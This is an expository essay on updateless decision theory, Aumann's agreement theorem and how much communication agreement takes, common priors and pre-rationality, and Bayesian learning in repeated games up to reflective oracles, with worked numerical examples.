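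The two methods can give different answers when an act after one observation affects a world in which the agent observes something else. Suppose Dai's urn program also adds a bonus of 1 bit whenever the first ball is white and S would have predicted 1/2 after a red ball. In runs that begin with red, predicting 1/2 instead of 4/9 lowers the score by only about 0.009 bits on average. Runs that begin with white are equally common, so the bonus more than makes up for this loss. After a red ball, the updateless agent therefore says 1/2, while an agent that updates still says 4/9. The updateless agent still knows how many balls of each color it has seen, but its output is no longer a report of what it expects to see.

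### Two principles in conflict

Dai returned to the case for updating in a November 2009 post, *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*. Economists usually base that case on the two principles Hammond used to defend the independence axiom: dynamic consistency (keeping to earlier plans) and consequentialism (ignoring what can no longer happen). Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about choice, without assuming any probabilities.

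Galanis notes that in ordinary problems, someone who updates and maximizes expected utility can satisfy both principles. In the mugging, the best plan before the toss is to pay, and the only reason to pay is a prize that was available only if the coin landed the other way.

Theorems like Ghirardato's don't settle this case, because they define an act as a list of what the agent would get in each state of the world. Omega makes what the agent receives after tails depend on its behaviour after heads, which that definition rules out. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism therefore conflict, and at least one must be weakened or dropped. Economists who study bets with unknown odds meet a similar conflict, and some relax dynamic consistency. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, propose two weaker forms of it. Updateless decision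 theory keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, as the updating rules of Hanany and Klibanoff do.

DiGiovanni would instead give up dynamic consistency, on the time-slice view that an agent's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers. A defender of paying may say that the agent is choosing a policy, and paying is the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni answers that it earns the most only when expected earnings are calculated from the prior. An agent who has seen heads is no longer uncertain about the coin, so judging the policy by the prior assumes the point in dispute.

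A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the disagreement. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver will rescue you only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your own arm if you failed to pay. Why not skip the bomb and just pay? To DiGiovanni, this is like asking why your mother, who finds you and the driver in the city, doesn't burn $5 because he demands it. She values your survival as much as you do, but you have already survived.

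DiGiovanni accepts that people might do well to convince themselves of updatelessness before the coin is tossed. That defence fails when no earlier self could have gained from a commitment, as with facts about whether one exists. It can also fail because people overrate their own resolutions. Habit and the effort already made to set out help someone keep a resolution to go to the gym, but someone who resolves to pay Omega and could still refuse may never have made the commitment that Omega rewards.

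In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), one reader pointed out that an agent can foresee that it will refuse Omega and never plan to do anything else. It then never breaks a plan, so in one sense it is dynamically consistent even though it doesn't pay. Dai replied that before hearing the result of the toss, such an agent would turn itself into one that pays, if it could. By its own theory, it should adopt a different theory. That is a serious defect in a theory for agents that can rewrite themselves, but a person who can't do so and has already seen heads can admit the defect and keep the $100.

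### Belief or caring

After seeing heads, an updateless agent still gives the tails world half the weight in its calculations. Yet if someone offered it an even bet on how the coin landed, it would bet on heads, because a bet it makes only after seeing heads pays out only in the heads world. Its weight of 1/2 for tails is therefore not a credence in the usual sense.

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) considers several interpretations of such weights. They might express an agent's beliefs about which possible world it is in. But before making any observations, the agent has no reason to favour one world over another, and the weights can't all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds. The weights might instead measure how real each world is, if worlds can be real to different degrees. But it then seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and nobody could know the degrees in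 advance. Or all the worlds might be real, and the weights might measure how much the agent cares about each.

The last reading suits an agent that never updates. When it sees heads, it learns where it is, but this gives it no reason to care less about what happens elsewhere. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) gives similar advice to an agent that can't tell which of several copies it is, saying "You're all your copies at once." The reading also fits the mathematics, because expected utility multiplies weights by values, so we can't tell from an agent's choice whether a large product comes from a large weight or a high value. Dai's first post had already described the weights as part of the agent's preferences about how the world-programs should run.

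An agent could fall between updating and updatelessness by caring somewhat less about the world it turns out not to be in. Suppose Omega's prize is $101 instead of $10,000. A fully updateless agent still pays the $100, for an average gain of 50 cents. An agent that cares 1% less about the other world values the prize at $99.99 and refuses. With the original prize, it would pay unless it cared less than a hundredth as much about the other world as about its own.

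A drawback of the caring reading is that it makes a prior very hard to criticize. An agent that cares only about worlds in which its lottery ticket wins will spend all its money on tickets, and on this reading it has odd tastes but has made no mistake. *What does probability really mean?* suggests that many people on LessWrong favoured the caring reading, but expresses reservations about it. A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) doubts that priors are wholly subjective, and thinks philosophers still have to work out what they are and what they should contain. *Probabilities are not the right concept* goes further, arguing that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact, and looks for a replacement for probabilities.

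### An agent bound by its first opinions

If the weights are beliefs, they can be wrong, and an agent that never revises them can't correct the error. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet one or the other, paying Omega is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Unlike an agent that updates, an updateless agent must still take No-mega into account after Omega appears. Others replied that an equally likely opposite predictor cancels out No-mega, but this holds only if the agent's prior gives the two equal weight.

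An updateless agent can repeat the error indefinitely. Suppose its prior assigns 90% probability to a world in which strangers keep asking it for $100, and 10% to a world in which nobody asks but a predictor pays it $10,000 for every request it would have granted in the first world. Under this prior, the expected gain from granting a request is 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100, or $910. An agent that updates would know after the first request that it was in the world without a predictor, and it would keep its money. The updateless agent knows this too, but it keeps paying every stranger who asks, and if the 10% was unreasonable to begin with, no experience will correct it.

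*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) makes this objection in general terms. Wyeth accepts that Bayesians are right to want consistent beliefs, but thinks updateless decision theory takes this demand too far. People with reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, which makes a poor prior tolerable. An updateless agent loses that protection. It should honour every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, and the theory's supporters disagree about how early. On the strictest version, that time is before the agent's own creation, in case somebody predicted its behaviour when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have to choose its commitments knowing only what pure reason could tell it about the universe.

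Some versions apply the same rule to mathematics. Suppose an agent hasn't worked out whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and gives both answers a probability of 1/2. Omega can use the digit in place of a coin. If the agent calculates the digit and finds that it has lost, the strict theory still requires it to pay, even though winning the prize was mathematically impossible, as it would not have been with an ordinary coin. Wyeth writes, "I just would not build a robot that way," pointing out that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

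An obvious fix is to start the commitments later, once the agent knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth asks why the agent shouldn't just bind itself at that point. The best answer is that no real agent can think of every useful commitment at once, so it needs to be able to honour those it works out later. Someone might also find a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become wise, but Wyeth doesn't know of one.

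Wyeth's own suggestion is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it knows at each moment to decide which policies to commit to. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". This approach reduces the damage from a bad prior but doesn't remove it. The agent would take one box if it had expected a problem like Newcomb's, but it would refuse an Omega that arrived without warning unless an earlier commitment covered the case. Wyeth admits that the agent might also make foolish commitments in its first moments, and that its policy could become too tangled for anyone to understand.

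### The trade-off with learning

Martín Soto raises a related problem about agents that deal with one another, in reply to people who expect superintelligent machines to avoid conflict because they will be updateless. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight and win. Ignoring what the other driver does can therefore be an advantage.

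Suppose two drivers are playing chicken, and we assign invented values of 10 for winning, 0 for swerving alone, 5 each for swerving together, and −20 each for a crash. Each driver can commit to going straight or can wait and respond, and two drivers who wait will both swerve. A driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from committing and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from waiting. If both drivers reason like this, both commit and they crash, even though each chose the best policy by their own prior.

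Soto had sometimes described updateless agents as scared of information. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent learns as much as any other and responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. He has a good point about the mugging, where the agent that updates is the one with a reason to avoid information. An evidential agent would pay up to $4,950 to answer Omega before seeing the coin rather than after.

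Soto agreed that updateless agents learn, and restated the problem as choosing which facts an action should depend on. A driver who responds to what the other driver does can avoid crashes but can also be exploited. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the other driver is like, which an updateless agent has to judge by its prior. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, and Soto knows of no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would avoid this.

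Another reader suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such agents would still pay when Omega used a coin, and thinking harder could never hurt them. Soto worried that the boundary between calculation and observation might not be sharp, and that an agent that respects it could lose to others that don't. The reader was willing to accept some such losses to avoid an agent bound by its early guesses about mathematics.

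## Whether reasoners who know each other's opinions can disagree

Two Bayesians who start from the same prior and see the same evidence end up with the same credences. It is less obvious that they must also agree when they have seen different evidence and know only each other's conclusions. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that they must, under these conditions:

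- Both are Bayesians who update by conditionalization.
- They have a common prior, meaning that they had the same credences before their evidence diverged.
- Their posteriors for the event in question are common knowledge. Each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across the theorem as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

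### Common knowledge and the proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows the instructor will be late, but each may think nobody else knows. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, everyone knows that everyone knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates the theorem with nine equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 9. Bob can tell only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Carly can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Each person's set of groups is called an information partition, because the groups cover every state without overlapping. A person knows a statement if it is true in every state they cannot rule out.

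Suppose the true state is 1, and Bob and Carly each assign a credence to the state being either 3 or 4. Bob's credence is 1/3, and Carly's is 1/2. Each can work out the other's credence. Bob knows that Carly is in her first group. Carly can't tell whether Bob is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but his credence would be 1/3 in either.

Carly and Bob know each other's credences and still disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their credences aren't common knowledge. As far as Carly knows, the state could be 4. If it were, Bob would think it might be 5 or 6, and in those states Carly's credence would be 0. So Carly doesn't know that Bob knows her credence.

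The set M contains every state that can be reached from the true state by repeatedly moving to another state in the same group, using either person's groups at each step. A statement is common knowledge if it is true in every state in M. Carly's groups connect state 1 to state 4, Bob's connect 4 to 5 and 6, Carly's connect those to 7 and 8, and Bob's connect those to 9. M therefore contains all nine states, so at this point nothing that distinguishes one state from another is common knowledge.

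The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob's credence in an event A is q and Carly's is r. M consists of whole groups of Bob's, and in each such group G his credence is q, so

P(A and G) = q × P(G)

Adding this up over all of Bob's groups in M gives

P(A and M) = q × P(M)

M also consists of whole groups of Carly's, so the same sum gives P(A and M) = r × P(M). Since P(M) is positive, q equals r. Someone who knew only what is common knowledge between the two would have this same credence in A.

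The argument needs Bob and Carly to share a prior only within M. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) proves a version that replaces the common prior with a condition of this kind. The two reasoners must assign the same probabilities given the information they have in common, but may differ elsewhere. The proof also requires both to be certain of their own credences and to treat anything they are certain of as part of their information.

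### Reaching agreement by announcing credences

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that people who don't yet have common knowledge of their credences can reach it by repeatedly announcing them. With a common prior and finitely many states, the announcements always end in agreement. In Liang's example, Bob speaks first and they take turns:

| Announcement | States it rules out | Bob's groups afterwards | Carly's groups afterwards |
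|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0 | {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} |
| Carly: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where she would have said 0 | {1,2,3}, {4} | {1,2,3,4} |
| Bob: 1/3 | 4, where he would have said 1 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| Carly: 1/3 | none | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |

Bob and Carly could each have predicted the other's first announcement, so neither learns anything about the state from it. But the first announcements make Bob's second 1/3 informative to Carly. If the state had been 4, Carly's 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6 for him, and he would have announced a credence of 1. When he repeats 1/3 instead, Carly learns that the state isn't 4, and she adopts his credence.

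Carly adopts Bob's number, and Bob keeps his. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, stresses that each person treats the other's credence as evidence of what the other has seen, which makes the process unlike haggling. Two people who agree at the start can also both change their credences. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, with equal probability. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two tosses, chosen separately at random, and both see heads. Each then has a credence of 90% that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces hers, Benjamin learns that she saw heads too. She may have seen the same toss, so his credence rises only to about 94%. When he announces that, she adopts it.

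Two people can agree without having used all their evidence. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret, both give a probability of 1/6 that they rolled the same number, whatever they rolled. They can tell each other this probability forever and learn nothing, although sharing their rolls would settle the question. Such cases are rare in the sense that a slight change in the probabilities can remove them. If each face of the dice had a slightly different probability, the probability each person gave would reveal their roll.

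Aumann gives a more everyday example in which two people start with Laplace's uniform prior over a coin's bias. One sees three heads and a tail, the other sees one head and three tails, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. They announce their probabilities of heads on the next toss, 2/3 and 1/3. A single head would also have led to 2/3, so the listener has to consider how many tosses might have produced that number. The theorem guarantees that further announcements will lead them to the same probability, but working out each step is hard even in this example.

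In *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, Dai points out that each person has to know the other's information partition exactly, and that one mistaken inference can ruin the exchange. Telling each other their evidence is usually much easier. He adds that even honest people with a common prior can reasonably disagree until the exchange is complete.

### How much conversation agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that such conversations might have to be absurdly long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found instead that two people with a common prior need at most

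1 / (δ × ε²)

messages to come within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To get within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, for example, 64 messages are enough. The limit is the same however much the two people know.

The proof tracks how the average squared credence, calculated from the common prior, changes with each announcement. After Alice announces her credence, Bob knows it and also has his own evidence, so the average square of his new credence exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. If their credences still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the increase is more than δ × ε². Bob's reply raises the average square again in the same way. Since no credence exceeds 1, the average square can't either, so there can be at most 1/(δ × ε²) such increases.

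People can say whether their credence is well above, well below or close to that of an onlooker who has heard only the conversation, instead of announcing an exact number. This multiplies the limit by a constant, though a large one in Aaronson's proof. Announcing credences is not always the quickest way to reach agreement. He describes cases in which each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the conversation takes nearly 1/ε² messages, when two messages with deliberately added noise would have been enough.

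The calculations are much harder than the conversation. Aaronson shows how people with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians by sampling possible states of the world and adding random noise to their messages, so that small errors don't matter. The work doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). That expression equals 262,144 in the example of 64 messages, so nobody could carry out the procedure. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) notes that the procedure also assumes people can already compute and sample from correct posteriors.

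Aaronson's limit also depends on what people announce. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers people who tell each other which action they expect to be best. Their conversation can be arbitrarily long even in problems that could be solved with little communication.

Another result, which Aaronson takes from Hanson, is easy to compare with real arguments. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, says 90%. Over all the situations in which they would have said these numbers, Bob's next estimate must average 90%. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, because Bob now knows Alice's estimate as well as his own evidence, so his new estimate is like hers after further evidence. In real arguments, someone in Alice's position would be surprised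 if Bob went up even to 15%.

### Whether everyone should have the same prior

If Bob and Carly had different priors, the last step of Aumann's proof would fail. Their credences could then be common knowledge and still differ, by exactly as much as their priors differ about A given M. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for different credences. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he thought the evidence was inconclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

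Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen defend the common prior by asking what made two people's priors differ. If the cause was different teachers, then the two had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teaching was evidence on which each of them updated. The same reply works for any earlier influence, until only their genes are left to explain the difference.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) extends the argument to genes. He introduces a "pre-prior", a person's credences about how people came to have their priors and about everything else. A person is "pre-rational" if their prior is what they would get by updating their pre-prior on the facts about who received which prior.

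Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one is 80% sure that the universe is infinite and the other is only 20% sure, because they inherited different versions of a gene by chance. The gene has nothing to do with the size of the universe, so learning who has which version shouldn't change anyone's credence that the universe is infinite. A pre-rational astronomer would therefore have the same prior with either version, which contradicts the supposition that the gene causes the difference.

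The astronomers can keep their different priors and remain pre-rational only if they disagree about where the priors came from. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior has no such connection to the truth. Hanson concludes that people have no basis for trusting their own prior over someone else's unless they have reason to think their own came from a process "substantially better at tracking truth".

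*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* considers the argument important, because many arguments for deferring to others depend on a common prior, but doubts that it is clearly right. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality* objects that someone born in the Dark Ages would probably have had much worse priors, and that this would be a mistake rather than a correct update on being born then. Hanson replied that such a person isn't pre-rational by his definition, and that he was concerned only with people who are sane and commonly believe each other to be sane. This restriction makes his argument less useful for real disagreements, in which people often doubt each other's sanity. People could also have different pre-priors, in which case Hanson's result wouldn't force them to agree.

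Aaronson rejects the common prior altogether. He argues that Sunday school lessons help create a five-year-old's prior, rather than update an existing prior over all possible religions. He also asks what the common prior would be. Shared human genes can't determine it, because a human would have no reason to think differently from a five-legged extraterrestrial before knowing which being they would become. A prior like Solomonoff's would still require an arbitrary choice of programming language.

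Aaronson says that working out what you would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting it, and that people's priors are partly what makes them different people. He doesn't conclude that every prior is reasonable. His account describes human disagreement better than the assumption of a common prior does, but it doesn't explain why a random gene should affect the astronomers' views about the universe.

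### Whether to defer to other people

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson argue that most disagreements are dishonest. They think people typically disagree because random influences on their beliefs combine with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. People object to this kind of self-flattery in others, so they violate their own standards. They can be dishonest in this way without deliberately lying, because people can deceive themselves. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague.

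Stubborn disagreement alone doesn't prove that people aren't perfect Bayesians with a common prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that any finite exchange of credences could be the start of a conversation between two such Bayesians, as long as nobody contradicts a credence of 0 or 1. For example, one person could keep saying 3/4 and the other 1/4 many times before they suddenly agreed. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis choose the prior and the evidence to fit the conversation, so they show only that such conversations are possible. Cowen and Hanson can still point out that people in real arguments usually expect their opponents to keep disagreeing in the same direction.

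Yudkowsky's short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when people can expect to know better than experts and institutions. He argues against what he calls "modest epistemology", the view that people should hardly ever trust their own judgement over the consensus of experts or the average opinion of their peers. He recommends considering how the other opinion came about. Anyone who finds a mistake in a stock price can make money by trading on it, which tends to correct the price, so an individual should rarely expect to do better than the market. But an outsider who finds a mistake in a central bank's policy can't easily profit by correcting it, and the bankers may lose little by being wrong.

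Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He believed that it was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost output. Economic growth improved after new leaders loosened the policy in 2013, which he counts as support for his view. He had followed economists whose arguments he found convincing, so he was choosing between experts instead of rejecting expertise. One success that he selected himself is weak evidence that he can reliably choose the right experts, and a scored list of all his disagreements with institutions would be better evidence. He accepts that overconfidence is a danger, but would rather people guard against it by making bets, running experiments and admitting mistakes than by adopting a general rule of modesty.

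Yudkowsky also thinks that no prior can rest on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so finding some bias in a prior's origins isn't automatically a reason to abandon it. Hanson agrees that a person with good grounds for trusting their own way of forming beliefs may keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky thinks a detailed argument about the subject can provide such grounds, but Hanson worries that the other side usually has a detailed argument too.

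Neither Aumann's theorem nor the exchange between Bob and Carly supports averaging two people's probabilities. Someone who hears only a friend's conclusion has to judge what the friend probably saw and how well the friend reasoned from it. In a discussion of *Aumann Agreement Is Common*, one reader accepts that everyday trust often leads people to agree easily and correctly, for instance when choosing a film, but objects to calling this Aumann agreement because the name suggests the certainty of a theorem. Teamwork helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, but team members could share evidence and arguments, so the result doesn't show how much hearing each other's probabilities alone would have helped.

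## How agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other

In Aumann's theorem, Bob and Carly had credences about a fact that didn't depend on what they believed. Another person's choice can be harder to forecast, because it may depend on their forecast of you. Your forecast then depends on theirs, which depends on yours, and so on without end. A Bayesian needs a probability for each thing the other person might do before calculating an expected utility, so something has to stop the regress.

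### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Ruth and Sam each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ruth wins a dollar from Sam if the pennies match, and Sam wins a dollar from Ruth if they differ.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each choose heads or tails. Ruth wins if their choices match, Sam wins if they differ, and each can predict the other perfectly. If Ruth is certain to play heads, Sam foresees it and plays tails. But Ruth foresees that too, so she plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens if she is certain to play tails. So Ruth can't both make a definite move that Sam foresees and make the best response to Sam.

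More computing power doesn't help. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are programs, each with unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's code. If Ruth's program runs Sam's to see what it does, and Sam's begins by running Ruth's, neither will ever finish.

Game theory's usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. Each can then forecast the other's probabilities correctly without knowing which move the other will make.

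This leaves open why a Bayesian would play that way. If Ruth thinks Sam is even slightly more likely to play heads than tails, her best response is to play heads every time. She is willing to randomize only if her credence is exactly 1/2, and then all her options have the same expected utility, so she has no reason to prefer tossing a fair coin. In some games the equilibrium strategy is also a poor choice. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually chosen rock. A Bayesian would naturally choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to pick all three equally often.

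### Harsanyi's types

In the 1960s Harsanyi found a way to contain part of the regress. He gave each player a "type", which covers everything that player privately knows and wants. A common prior assigns a probability to every combination of types, and each player conditionalizes on their own type. Suppose someone is selling a used car, with these invented probabilities:

| | Expert buyer | Novice buyer |
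|---|---|---|
| Sound car | 40% | 10% |
| Faulty car | 10% | 40% |

An expert buyer gives the car an 80% chance of being sound, and a novice gives it 20%. A seller who knows that the car is sound thinks there is an 80% chance that the buyer is an expert. The seller is therefore 80% confident that the buyer's credence is 80%, and 20% confident that it is 20%. Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on to any level, follow from the same table.

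The table doesn't show what each type of player will do, so game theorists usually assume that the players are in equilibrium and know one another's strategies. That assumption would be easier to accept if players could reach an equilibrium by watching each other play.

### The grain of truth

Suppose Ruth and Sam play the same game repeatedly. A strategy, which is game theory's word for a policy, fixes a player's move, or the probability of each move, after every possible history of play. Ruth starts with a prior over the strategies Sam might be using, updates it after each round, and plays the best response to what she now believes. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy Sam actually uses.

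Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that Bayesian players who all satisfy this condition eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The players must know their own payoffs and see every move, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs. For any margin, however small, there comes a time after which they almost certainly act much as they would in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than that margin by changing strategy.

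The argument starts from the same bound on logarithmic scores that shows Solomonoff's prior predicts well. Ruth's prior gives Sam's strategy some probability, so over an endless game her forecasts must become almost as good as those of someone who knew his strategy from the start. If Sam's forecasts of her improve in the same way, both best respond to nearly correct forecasts, which is roughly an equilibrium. Each may still be wrong about how the other would respond to moves that neither makes.

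Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player considers only strategies of cooperating until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defecting forever. These include the strategy of never being the first to defect.

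If Ruth is sure that Sam will first defect in round 10, and she cares about later rounds nearly as much as earlier ones, she should cooperate through round 8 and defect in round 9. This earns her 3 and 4 points in rounds 8 and 9, instead of the 4 and 1 she would get by defecting a round earlier. If she is unsure when Sam will defect, she should cooperate until the risk becomes too high and then defect for good. Either way, her best response is a strategy that Sam considered possible. A prior that gives every strategy on the list some probability therefore contains a grain of truth. The two players either cooperate forever or, after some round, both defect forever.

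### Why the condition is hard to meet

The example works because the list is short. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that it fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. After a round in which both have defected, a player who suspects the other of using tit-for-tat may do best to cooperate once, in the hope of restarting cooperation. No strategy on the longer list cooperates at that point, since even tit-for-tat would copy the defection. If the new strategy is added, the best responses to the enlarged list may again lie outside it.

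Learning can push players outside the range of their own beliefs even when those beliefs look open-minded. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), consider players of matching pennies who each assume that the other chooses heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose Ruth and Sam start with Laplace's even spread over that probability, use his rule of succession, and play heads when they are indifferent:

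| Round | Ruth's credence that Sam plays heads | Ruth plays | Sam's credence that Ruth plays heads | Sam plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 | Heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 | Tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 3/4 | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | 4/5 | Tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | Tails | 2/3 | Tails |

In round 4, Sam gives heads a probability of 80%, but Ruth is certain to play tails. Neither player ever randomizes, so each gives the other's actual strategy a probability of zero. Over a long game, each will play heads about half the time, and an onlooker who saw only the totals might think they had found the equilibrium.

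Considering every possible strategy doesn't solve the problem either. There are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability, just as no prior can give a positive probability to every number between 0 and 1. If a player considers only strategies that a computer could carry out, predicting all of them requires an uncomputable method, as Putnam's argument showed, and the best response to those predictions may be uncomputable too.

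The economist John Nachbar proved that the difficulty is general. According to Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, players whose beliefs are diverse enough will, in many repeated games, each choose a strategy that the other was certain they wouldn't. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs have all three of these properties:

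- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies that the other considers possible, they learn to forecast each other's moves.
- **Diversity.** If the players consider a strategy possible, they also consider simple variations on it possible.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response that the other considers possible.

A 2003 draft of the later paper explains the conflict with an "evil twin". Suppose Ruth's best response in matching pennies is a strategy that makes a definite move in each round, and Sam considers it possible that she will play it. By diversity, Ruth must consider it possible that Sam will play the strategy's evil twin, which always does the opposite. By learnability, Ruth would learn to predict Sam if he played that way, and a best response would then win nearly every round. But her strategy loses every round to its evil twin, so it can't be a best response. In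 effect, each player with diverse, learnable beliefs is certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. To reach an equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only one another's optimal play, not strategies that nobody has a reason to use. Norman shows that under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, in which players want their choices to fit together.

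Foster and Young's theorem is harder to avoid, because it makes no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. They change matching pennies so that the winner receives a treat instead of a dollar, and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Sam gets a Coke if he wins with tails and a bag of chips if he wins with heads. To simplify their example, suppose that losing costs him nothing and that his credence that Ruth will play heads is 0.4. He is then indifferent only if

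0.4 × value of the Coke = 0.6 × value of the chips

so the Coke must be worth exactly 1.5 times as much to him as the chips. If it is worth 1.5001 times as much, he plays tails for certain.

After ten rounds, Sam could have seen only finitely many histories, so he could have reached only finitely many credences. Each credence makes him indifferent between his moves at exactly one ratio. If his tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they match one of these ratios is zero. The same reasoning applies to Ruth and to every later round, so neither of them ever randomizes. But if both make definite moves, their forecasts can't both be accurate, because one of them would then want to switch.

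This argument covers players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead, in games like matching pennies, where every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. If each payoff includes a small random amount known only to the player who receives it, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to an equilibrium.

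The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. Real people who slightly prefer tails will sometimes play heads anyway, so they can behave randomly without being exactly indifferent. Players who only approximately optimize can come close to equilibrium in any repeated game with suitable priors. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about people but a serious problem for the ideal Bayesian agent.

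The Alignment Forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* calls the grain of truth requirement very strict and considers agents whose models describe only part of an opponent's behaviour. Reflective oracles are one way to keep the requirement.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano invented a kind that can answer questions about programs that use the oracle themselves. These programs may also toss coins. A query consists of a program and a number p, and it asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. A reflective oracle follows three rules:

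1. If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way at random, with any chance of a yes.

The third rule covers programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite.

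Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 1/2, then 1 − x is greater than 1/2, and the first rule requires the oracle to answer yes every time, which is a contradiction. If x is greater than 1/2, the second rule requires it to answer no every time, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. If the program's threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

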